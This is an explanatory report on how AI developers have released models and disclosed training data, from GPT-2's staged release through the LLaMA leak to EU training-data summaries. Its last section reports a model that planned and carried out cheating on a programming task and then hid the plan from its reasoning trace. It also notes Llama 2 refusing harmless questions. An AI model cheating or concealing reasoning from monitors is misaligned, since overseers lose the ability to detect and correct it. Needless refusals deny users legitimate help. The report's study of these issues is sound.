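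*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full report, includes a second study without this human selection. OpenAI used each of the three larger models to generate 300 stories from the opening sentence of a Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements. Kreps and McCain then recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

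The average credibility score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. One reader noticed that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars, but many others explained away mistakes if the story seemed plausible. Some readers suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written the stories.

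The difference in scores between the two largest models was not statistically significant, which made OpenAI more willing to release the largest. But the difference was small partly because OpenAI had already released the 774-million-parameter model, and the full model did score significantly higher than the one released in May. A developer that compares each model only with its own previous release could eventually release a dangerous one through a series of small increases in capability.

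OpenAI first tried to detect GPT-2's writing with a simple program that compared the frequencies of words and word pairs. Half the test samples were human writing, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The program correctly classified 88% of samples for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. When OpenAI limited the models to the 40 most likely words at each step, which produces less varied text, those figures rose to 97% and 93%. A stronger detector, fine-tuned from another language model called RoBERTa, recognised the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy.

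In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need a detection rate of 99.9% or more, but the detector reached only about 95%. Suppose one post in 100 comes from a machine, and the detector misclassifies 5% of both machine and human posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495 written by people. OpenAI accepted that 95% was too low to rely on without human judgement and other clues, such as how many accounts share an internet address. So nine months of research had not produced a reliable detector when OpenAI released the full model.

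The tests also bear on Gokaslan and Cohen's argument that defenders needed the model itself. Detectors trained on text from small models did badly on text from larger ones, so researchers needed text from the full model. But OpenAI had published samples of that text in May, without the weights. The samples were less useful for detecting text from a fine-tuned model. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, one detection method's accuracy fell to 76%.

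### The search for misuse

Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, one each on white-supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writing. They had each copy complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources and mostly kept to the ideology, although the white-supremacist one produced an attack on Christianity. This showed that extremists could use GPT-2 for propaganda, but it gave no evidence that any of them wanted to.

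OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, but few explicit plans and no sign that anyone was writing the software to carry them out. The discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed them to the media attention in February. This supports critics of the publicity, since the warnings seem to have drawn attention to possible misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see what skilled criminals or governments were doing, though they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

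As far as OpenAI could tell, no large harm followed the staged release. That could be because GPT-2 was too weak to interest propagandists, or because the delay gave platforms and researchers useful time to prepare. We can't test what a full release in February 2019 would have done. The evidence slightly suggests the delay was unnecessary, because from late August anyone could download the Brown copy or the 774-million-parameter model, whose output was nearly as credible as the full model's, and OpenAI had still seen no misuse by November. But that evidence covers only a few months and only less skilled attackers.

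The better argument for the delay is that it changed how people published. The Grover team also held back its largest models at first and gave other researchers early access. Hugging Face, then a small language-software company, decided not to release some of its models. OpenAI's sharing agreement and samples were useful too, but OpenAI could have offered both and still committed to a release date, as Zhang had suggested.

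### A precedent for both sides

People who favour caution have mostly tried to improve on OpenAI's procedure. OpenAI had chosen its own partners in 2019, but Stanford's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it after an unflattering finding. Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report, noted in 2023 that some experts still recommended staged release. OpenAI did not repeat the full sequence with its next model, GPT-3, and instead sold access to it.

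*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later joined Anthropic, reconsiders the decision. Clark compares himself to a trader who is right about where the market will go but wrong about when. Willison notes that Clark now warns against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present, though he still wants governments to monitor AI's effects on society. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) reports that the cost of copying GPT-2 had fallen so far that anyone could train the smallest version from scratch for about $20, although OpenAI had never withheld that version.

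Critics more often cite GPT-2 as an example of hype. In April 2026, a Hacker News user posted an old Slate article about it under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)* (surprisetalk, 2026), and one commenter put GPT-2 first in a list of OpenAI's exaggerations. One forum comment is weak evidence of wider opinion, but the suspicion matters for later models that developers have restricted, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The GPT-2 case is a good reason to ask for evidence when a lab calls its model dangerous, but not to assume that the lab is wrong, because a model that can break into computers poses different risks from a text generator that made basic mistakes.

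## Did limiting access to customers or researchers satisfy the critics?

OpenAI finished GPT-3 in 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and let approved users send text to the model over the internet. Over the next three years, other developers tried other compromises, such as giving weights only to researchers or publishing them with a list of forbidden uses.

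| Date | Model | Access rule | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Approved users, through an API | OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021 |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B (Meta) | Researchers on request, for noncommercial use | Meta had approved 668 applicants by late July |
| July 2022 | BLOOM (BigScience) | Anyone, except for listed uses | BigScience could not monitor use |
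| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion (Stability AI) | Anyone, except for listed uses | Users switched off its image filter |
| November 2022 | Galactica (Meta) | Public demo, and weights for noncommercial use | Meta withdrew the demo on the third day |
| February 2023 | LLaMA (Meta) | Researchers on request, for noncommercial use | The weights leaked within about a week |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | Anyone who accepted the licence, except the largest companies | Protesters gathered at a Meta office |

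### GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the weights. The first it listed was that customers would help pay for its research. It also thought the model was so expensive to run that only large companies could have used the weights. Finally, it could cut off an API customer who misused the model.

OpenAI required people to apply to join a private beta, and developers had to pass a review before they launched an application. The review asked about who would use the application, how they might misuse it and how open-ended it was. OpenAI was most wary of tools that would let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. Tens of thousands of people applied to a separate programme for academics, but OpenAI admitted very few at first and gave priority to research on fairness.

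In September 2020 OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company the year before. OpenAI (2020) promised that API users would notice no change. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo this meant that Microsoft had unique access to the model's code.

CNN (2020) reported that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, called the deal "the opposite of open". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that the company should rename itself "ClosedAI". Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, defended OpenAI in the same article. He thought it was still trying to benefit humanity and had become more commercial because it had to compete with corporate labs.

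The Microsoft licence gave one company more access than everyone else. OpenAI's need for money and computing power explains this better than a wish to prevent misuse does. But OpenAI may still have worried about misuse, since it could trust Microsoft with the code and distrust the public. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, saying that its safeguards had improved. The complaint about its name continued, and in February 2023 Musk was still calling it a "closed source, maximum-profit company", according to Fortune (2023).

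### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, gave the most careful defence of this arrangement in *Structured access* (2022). Under structured access, people use a model remotely through controlled interactions, without getting a copy. The developer has to limit what they can do with the model and stop them from getting around those limits by altering or reverse-engineering it.

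The defence depends on a distinction between information and tools. A model's weights are information, which people can copy and can't be made to forget. But a model is also a tool, and people can use it while it stays on someone else's computers. Shevlane argued that staged release had treated GPT-2 as information and shared it a piece at a time, which was a crude way to prevent misuse because the smaller models were worse for beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. Microsoft had similarly released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the code that retrieves its replies. Users couldn't use the chatbot until they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

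With an API, the developer can allow one use of a model and forbid another. Shevlane's thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 treated medical diagnosis and sorting people by protected characteristics as risky, although neither had featured in the debate about GPT-2. Developers, he suggests, think harder about risks once they can act on them.

In April 2021, OpenAI's monitoring found that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI had the game's makers add a filter. Some players then complained about privacy and false alarms, such as a warning over an "8-year-old laptop". The filter was clumsy, but OpenAI could not have required one if the game had run on a downloaded model.

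The other incident went unnoticed. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a Berkeley undergraduate without access to GPT-3, found a doctoral student who would run his prompts. He posted the resulting self-help articles under a human byline for about two weeks before choosing to stop, and one reached the top of Hacker News. He told Shevlane that nothing in the text itself was suspicious and that the deception lay in where he posted it. Another of Shevlane's interviewees thought it would be easy to get access as a researcher on fake news and secretly use the same account to run a fake news factory.

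Some critics objected that the API gave OpenAI too much power. Shevlane agreed that it was a form of power but thought it would make AI easier for governments to regulate, because a law could require the company to block particular uses. Such a law would be much less effective if millions of people had their own copies. This is a reasonable argument about what governments could do, but in those years OpenAI made the rules for GPT-3 by itself. Shevlane suggested in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that a neutral third party make these decisions.

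He also admitted that researchers needed more than a text box. He proposed that labs run outsiders' code on the model and send back the results, offer copies of the model from earlier stages of training, and give researchers special logins. Progress was slow enough that Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) still wrote in *Position Paper* that the effects of different styles of access were not well understood.

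### Volunteers build an open alternative

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but published a paper explaining that a larger model trained on more text would perform better. Connor Leahy, the student who decided not to release his copy of GPT-2, told Shevlane that 99.9% of GPT-3's damage was done when that paper appeared.

In July 2020, a month after the API opened, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a Discord group to replicate GPT-3 in the open. The group became EleutherAI and published a large text collection called the Pile at the end of 2020, the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. Stella Biderman, who later led the group, told US senators that its founders felt OpenAI's secrecy had stifled innovation and research into the technology's limits and biases. Leahy told VentureBeat that he wanted academics to have these models "instead of having everything locked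 inside industry labs".

If the paper did most of the damage, releasing weights afterwards would add little, which would make Leahy's two decisions easier to reconcile. EleutherAI argued similarly that the most dangerous 1% of users would probably cause more than 99% of the harm. These users would have the money to train their own models, as several companies in China, South Korea and the United States already had, so EleutherAI concluded that trying to keep the technology from them was futile.

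That argument is persuasive about governments, but the 99% figure was a guess, and a spammer or small-time fraudster could not train a model like GPT-3. EleutherAI itself had trouble training one that large. Its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, had about a ninth as many weights as GPT-3 and came out 20 months after the API. Withholding GPT-3's weights therefore delayed outsiders much longer than withholding GPT-2's had, since two students copied GPT-2 in six months. It also delayed the academics whom EleutherAI wanted to help.

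### OPT-175B, for approved researchers

Meta tried to help researchers in May 2022 with OPT-175B, a model the same size as GPT-3. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) complained that companies offering models through APIs withheld the weights, which made the models hard to study. They released versions with up to 66 billion weights to anyone, and offered the largest to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. They also published their code and training logbook. Meta AI explained in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) that the licence forbade commercial use to prevent misuse and keep the focus on research.

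Tech Policy Press described GPT-3 as open for applications but closed for research. OPT-175B was roughly the reverse, since a linguist could study its internals but a startup could not sell anything built on it.

Leahy welcomed the logbook but told IEEE Spectrum in *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI* (2022) that a model available only on request, for noncommercial use, "falls short of truly open". According to UC Irvine's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI*, Sameer Singh, a language-model researcher at the university, also praised the logbook but wanted commercial access to at least the smaller models. He suspected the restrictions had less to do with possible harm than developers claimed.

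Some of the warnings about harm came from Meta's own researchers. Computing based the headline *Facebook's new language model has 'high propensity to generate toxic language'* on their findings. OPT-175B did worse than GPT-3 in most categories of a standard test for stereotypes, and the researchers blamed the unmoderated Reddit discussions in its training text. They considered the technology premature for commercial use, which supports Meta's stated reason for the licence.

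By late July more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for OPT-175B, and Meta had approved 668, or about 15%, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022). Staff checked each request by hand and gave priority to applicants who had published papers, had a university or industry lab email address, and could describe their plans in detail. These were sensible ways to screen out frauds, but they favoured established researchers, even though Meta had said it wanted to bring more voices into the debate. A self-taught volunteer like those at EleutherAI would have had low priority.

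### Open weights with forbidden uses

Some developers stopped choosing who could use their models and instead tried to restrict what people did with them. In July 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers that Hugging Face had organised, published BLOOM. The model had 176 billion weights, covered 46 human languages and was trained on a French public supercomputer. Members of EleutherAI contributed to it.

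Anyone could download BLOOM, but its Responsible AI License banned a list of uses, including giving medical advice, predicting whether someone would commit a crime, and spreading falsehoods to harm people. Anyone who shared a modified version had to pass on the same restrictions. These bans disqualified BLOOM as open source under the Open Source Initiative's long-standing definition, which does not allow a licence to exclude fields of use. They were also weak protection, because BigScience could sue someone who broke the terms only if it found out. The licence was more likely to deter a hospital, whose lawyers would read it carefully, than a fraudster.

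Stability AI chose a similar licence for Stable Diffusion, which it released openly on 22 August 2022. The package included a filter for sexual images, which users could switch off by editing a little code. On 20 September Representative Anna Eshoo, a Democrat whose district included part of Silicon Valley, wrote to the White House's national security adviser and its science office. She reported that people had used the model to make pornography, some of it showing real people, and pictures of violently beaten Asian women. Eshoo said she supported wider access to AI, but she asked the officials to use any powers they had, including export controls, against the release of unsafe models.

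The images she described were a better argument than the predictions about GPT-2, because the harm had already happened. But it was too late to apply her remedy to the original Stable Diffusion. Stability removed much of the sexual material from the training data for version 2, which it released that November. Emad Mostaque, its chief executive, said an open model able to draw both children and sexual images was unacceptable. Many users complained that Stability had censored the model and made it worse, and they could keep using the old version.

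### Three days of Galactica

Meta published Galactica, a model for scientists, on 15 November 2022. Meta had trained it on 48 million scientific articles, according to *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. Its public demo could write summaries, encyclopedia entries and papers, and the weights were available to download for noncommercial use.

Scientists quickly found that Galactica made things up. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew and got answers that were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. He warned that it could flood science with convincing fakes. Other users got it to write an article about the history of bears in space. Meta took the demo down on 17 November.

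Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained on Twitter that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing the demo, and asked the critics whether they were happy. The demo was the easiest way to use the model and the only form of access Meta could take back. Withdrawing it stopped curious people from trying the model and finding its faults, but researchers could still download the weights, and so could anyone who wanted to fake a paper.

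Criticism changed what Meta did within three days, but it had less effect on the industry. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two weeks later, and it became very popular even though it also invented facts and references. The reception was probably different partly because Meta had promoted Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge, where confident mistakes are especially damaging.

### LLaMA leaks

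When Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, it returned to gated research access and reviewed applications one by one. The largest version had 65 billion weights. Mark Zuckerberg said the company was committed to "this open model of research" (Fortune, 2023).

On 3 March someone posted a link to LLaMA's weights on the forum 4chan, using BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also helps distribute it. Another person then proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, supposedly to save the company bandwidth. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that helped people get copies, but said it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

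Gating fails if any one recipient leaks the files, so small risks add up. Suppose a developer approves 668 applicants, as Meta had for OPT-175B by July 2022, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^668, or about 51%, so the developer would face nearly even odds of a leak even with very trustworthy recipients. The risk grows as it admits more people, and many applicants are laboratories, where several people may be able to copy the files. An API doesn't have this weakness, because a dishonest user like Porr's friend can pass on the answers but not the model.

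Programmers soon had small versions of LLaMA running on laptops. In mid-March a Stanford team published Alpaca, which it had made for less than $600 by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written with the help of an OpenAI model. Stanford soon closed its public demo because of hosting costs and the model's false and harmful answers, but others could repeat the method. Limiting access to researchers had not satisfied the critics, because businesses still had no legal right to use LLaMA and people who ignored the licence could use it however they liked.

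Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg on 6 June. They thought Meta had done so little to protect the model that it should have expected it to spread, and they listed fraud, spam, malware and harassment among the dangers. They wrote that LLaMA had produced a note from someone posing as a person's son and asking for money to get out of trouble, while ChatGPT had refused the same request. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks before release and what it was doing about misuse afterwards.

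Their example is a good one, but it shows the lack of refusal training more than the effect of the leak. LLaMA was a research model that Meta had not trained to refuse requests, so an approved researcher would have got the same note. Tighter control over who received the model would have kept it from more people without making it more likely to refuse.

### Meta opens the gate

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators wrote, Meta released Llama 2 to almost everyone. People could download the weights after accepting a licence, and most businesses could use them for free. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission. Licensees could not use the model's output to improve other large language models, or use the model for any purpose on a list of prohibited uses.

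This time Meta included chat versions with refusal training. It held back a version with 34 billion weights because it had not had time to test it enough. Both steps addressed part of the senators' complaint, though the letter probably did not cause them, since Meta had begun training Llama 2 in January. Meta also widened access to its models, although the letter implied that it should restrict access.

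Two days after Meta released Llama 2, the Open Source Initiative objected to Meta calling it open source, because the licence excluded some users and uses. Some users found the chat versions too cautious. For example, the models refused harmless questions containing the word "kill", such as how to kill a computer program. Anyone with the weights could remove these refusals cheaply, which pleased the people complaining about caution but alarmed those worried about misuse.

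On 29 September a small group protested outside Meta's office in San Francisco against what they called "irreversible proliferation". The organiser, Holly Elmore, who campaigned for a pause in advanced AI development, objected that anyone could modify published weights and nobody could recall them. Keeping the weights behind an API would have met that objection, but Etzioni had suggested the name "ClosedAI" three years earlier in response to that same arrangement.

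## Why do developers say so little about training data and methods?

When Meta released Llama 2's weights to almost everyone in July 2023, it described the training text only as a new mix of data from publicly available sources. A developer can therefore satisfy people who want weights while disclosing almost nothing about its training data.

### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains 98 pages of test results and safety findings, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, but little about how OpenAI made the model. It discloses that OpenAI used public and licensed data, then fine-tuned the model with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

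OpenAI published much more about GPT-3 than about its models since GPT-4. Readers have to piece together the details of these newer models from system cards, launch posts and product pages, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026).

Fortune (2023) reported that Walid Magdy, a fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, revived the name "ClosedAI". Other critics had scientific objections. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told The Verge that people need to know what went into a model to judge where it will fail. He said he wouldn't trust a self-driving car that had never been trained in snow. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted OpenAI's right to keep business secrets but asked how outside researchers could suggest fixes for a model they knew nothing about.

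Secrecy about training data also makes test scores harder to trust, because a model may do well on questions it has already seen. OpenAI checked for this and found that parts of BIG-bench, a well-known test, were accidentally included in GPT-4's training data. It left BIG-bench out of its results, but nobody outside the company could repeat the check on the other tests.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision in an interview with The Verge (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build, and many other companies wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition, but he expected that to change as models became capable of great harm. He said OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research so openly in its early years. He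 acknowledged that more people studying a model would learn more about it, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access.

Sutskever's ranking is believable because safety would have been the more flattering reason to put first. Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thought both reasons were good but did not want individual companies to make such decisions alone. She wanted independent third parties to examine the risks.

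### Rivals

A competitor that knew how OpenAI had chosen, filtered and mixed its training text could skip months of expensive experiments. Sutskever had this in mind when he told Vincent that "training data is technology". His claim is plausible for the filtering and mixing, but a list of the main websites or a figure for electricity use would help a rival much less.

The advantage of keeping a method secret also fades. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which did about as well on many tests, along with an account of how it had trained the model. A four-month lead can be worth a lot of money in this industry, so OpenAI's silence may have been sensible. But that is a reason to delay disclosure, and a company could publish a method once it had replaced the model.

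IBM has disclosed much more than OpenAI. It reported that one of its small Granite models cost about $10 million, of which $4 million went on processing data and only $2 million on the final training run. IBM had less to lose from disclosure because it sells to businesses that want reassurance about what they are buying, and it is not competing to build the strongest model. Open Future (2024), a European group that campaigns for shared access to knowledge, accepts that trade secrets exist but argues they should not be a blanket excuse for hiding what is in the data.

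### Copyright

Meta was more open about its first LLaMA model. Its February 2023 paper listed the sources of the training text, including Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that EleutherAI had included in the Pile. In July, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta, and their complaint relied on that paper. Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2 without a list of sources. That was probably too soon for the lawsuit to be the cause, but any company lawyer could see that the earlier list had helped the plaintiffs.

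The Anthropic settlement shows how much the risk can cost. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, which under American law requires no permission, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Because it was paying for how it had obtained the books, a company that had bought or licensed all its training data would have less to fear from publishing a full list. Other judges may still disagree about whether training itself is fair use.

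Secrecy also helps a company in court. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that authors and publishers must prove that a developer used their work. A developer that publishes its sources may be giving them that proof. When Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in GPT-4's training data, Sutskever did not reply, though his silence isn't an admission. Companies have an obvious incentive to stay quiet, but the evidence that copyright is the reason they do is mostly circumstantial.

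Partial disclosure, such as a list of titles, would not help much, because the list would give authors the information they need but also grounds to sue. Whether that legal risk is a reason against disclosure depends on whose interests are considered, since avoiding a justified lawsuit benefits the company at the author's expense.

### Privacy and dangerous knowledge

Privacy is a better reason to withhold the data itself. In 2020 researchers led by Nicholas Carlini of Google got GPT-2 to repeat passages from its training text, some of which contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Publishing a whole dataset would make such records much easier to find. The objection is even stronger for private conversations. OpenAI may train its models on ChatGPT conversations, depending on users' settings, and hardly anyone would want it to publish those for research.

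Outsiders can find serious problems in data only if they can examine it. LAION-5B is a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images, and Stability AI used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the German non-profit that published the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version the next year. Before the withdrawal anyone could have followed the links, so publishing the list had helped to spread the images as well as expose them. Nobody outside a closed lab can run the same check on its data. Giving auditors access under a confidentiality agreement would allow that check without making the data public.

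The case for hiding dangerous knowledge is strongest for a small part of what labs withhold. If a developer removes papers about making viruses more contagious from its training data, it shouldn't publish those papers as a collection, but it could still say which subjects it filtered and how well the filter worked. Whether to publish a powerful training method is harder to judge, because one that makes a model better at mathematics may also make it better at planning an attack. But only groups that can afford to train a large model could use the method, so secrecy mainly slows governments and companies. Disclosing the number of weights in GPT-4, or the brand of chip used to train it, probably wouldn't have helped a terrorist.

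### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) is an attempt by researchers at Stanford and other universities to measure how much developers disclose. Its method comes from social science, where indexes such as the UN's Human Development Index combine many measurements into one score. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about a company's main model, such as whether the company disclosed the size of its training data, and give a point for each yes. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover the resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its use. Two researchers score each answer separately, and the company can then dispute the result.

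| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected what companies had already published |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled six |

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that transparency got worse after 2024. Among companies in both editions, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. But the researchers had also made the test harder, keeping only nine of the old questions unchanged and writing 55 new ones. The method also explains some of the earlier rise in scores, because in 2024 companies could earn points by giving the researchers previously unpublished information.

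The averages are therefore weak evidence of either a rise or a fall. Cases where a company stopped disclosing something it had previously disclosed are stronger evidence. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, reported its model's training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. Fewer companies described the stages of training than before. Only seven of the 23 companies that the researchers approached in 2025 agreed to submit a report, half as many as the year before.

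Companies scored lowest on disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages. They averaged 15%, and eight of the 13 got no points. The average across all 13 was 26% for computing and 31% for how they acquired data, but 69% for their rules on acceptable use. No company revealed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so the doubt about GPT-4's exam scores now applies to the test results of all 13 companies.

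The index also shows that open weights do not guarantee a high score. IBM, which publishes its weights, came first with 95 points. But Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, probably the best-known open-weight developers of that year, finished in the bottom half. Writer, a business software company that kept its weights private, scored 72. Nvidia and Microsoft, which organised support for open weights in July 2026, had declined to take part in the index.

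### Does "open source" include the data?

The Open Source Initiative published a separate definition of open source for AI in October 2024. To meet it, developers must release the weights and the code for training and running the model. They must also give enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. This includes describing all the data, explaining how they obtained and filtered it, and saying where others can get any that is public or for sale. They do not have to release data that they cannot legally share.

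The Initiative was thinking of cases such as a medical model trained on patient records. If open source required publishing the records, nobody could make such a model open source. A contributor to *Training data access*, a discussion on the Initiative's forum, similarly treated releasing data and disclosing what it was as separate duties, since developers often can't do the first but can always do the second at some level of detail.

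Some free-software advocates thought the Initiative had conceded too much. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, argued that the definition eroded the meaning of "open source". Programmers can study software because they have its source code, and these critics see training data as the closest thing a model has to source code. Meta, by contrast, objected that no single definition could cover such complex technology. Its Llama models, whose licence the Initiative had already rejected, also fail to meet the new definition's data requirements.

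The comparison with source code is only partly right. People who adapt a model usually start from the weights because retraining would cost too much, so the Initiative's compromise suits them better than it suits researchers who need the data. The compromise is also hard to verify, because nobody can be sure a description is good enough to build an equivalent model until someone spends the money to try.

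Still, the Initiative's definition is much stricter than common usage. Companies often call a model open source when they have published only its weights, and few of them could list the sources of their training data as the definition requires.

### The European Union's summary

The European Union's AI Act makes a weaker form of disclosure compulsory. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, whether or not they release the weights. *Recital 107*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, shows that legislators wanted the summary to be broad instead of technically detailed, so that it would protect trade secrets while helping copyright holders enforce their rights.

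Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers tick a range for the amount of data, name large public datasets and list the websites they used most. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that developers had to list the top 10% of domain names, but that it was unclear whether this meant 10% overall or for text, images and video separately. Open Future complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had accepted broad ranges where the group had wanted exact figures.

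The duty to publish a summary of training data began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until a year later, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Several large companies took advantage of the delay. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no proper summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI as of March 2026. It found good ones from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, which undermines any claim that the work is too burdensome for a rich company.

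*Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, more than seven months after OpenAI released the model and three days before enforcement began. Critics had been complaining for a year, so the threat of fines explains the timing better than the criticism does. OpenAI published the summary for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on time.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) fills in every section of the form but reveals little. For the amount of text, OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest range, which covers both 11 trillion and 100 trillion. It named one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, without saying which versions it had used. Where the form called for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI listed types of website, such as "legal and government resources". A newspaper could not tell from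 this whether OpenAI had used its articles.

Other developers also said little. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin assessed the training-data summaries it could find. No developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and some had put their summaries on pages that the researchers found only by accident.

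By the autumn, AIAL's running count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to lack one. It grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta had earned better than a C+ for either. The best marks went to small or publicly funded projects, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus. IBM, which scored highest on the transparency index, was missing summaries for several of its newer Granite models. According to AIAL, the Commission is investigating compliance. It can fine companies that fall short.

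### Hidden reasoning

With o1, OpenAI also began to withhold reasoning traces and showed users only a summary written by another model. It gave several reasons in its announcement, including competitive advantage. Another was that it wanted to monitor the traces for signs of bad intentions, which would work only if it did not train the model to make them look acceptable. Without that training, the traces might contain things OpenAI did not want users to see. The company emailed some users who tried to extract the traces and threatened to cut off their access.

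Oversight researchers, like OpenAI, want the traces because they can reveal misbehavior. In March 2025 OpenAI described a model that wrote in its trace that it would cheat on a programming task, and then did so. When the company penalized such statements in training, the model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it in the trace. An outsider who read only a summary might have missed both the plan and its disappearance. Traces are imperfect evidence, though. Anthropic found that when its Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer a question, the trace mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

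Labs also worry about distillation, which has since become a diplomatic dispute. A reasoning trace is much more useful than a bare answer for training another model because it includes the intermediate steps. DeepSeek demonstrated this when it used about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model to make the small versions that people ran at home. Hiding traces makes copying harder but does not prevent it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of prompting Claude to write out the reasoning behind its finished answers, which would produce similar training material.

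DeepSeek showed R1's full reasoning traces, and within weeks OpenAI began giving users more detailed summaries. But Anthropic, which had shown raw reasoning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, switched mostly to summaries with Claude 4 in May. Google made a similar change that month, which annoyed developers who had used the traces to find mistakes. Since then, the leading closed models have mostly shown summaries, and people who want complete traces have generally had to use open-weight models.

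A lab can meet the demand for oversight without showing its models' reasoning traces to everyone. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access to the model's reasoning traces. A few trusted testers are unlikely to distil the model. But they see only what the lab agrees to show them, and other researchers have to rely on their reports.

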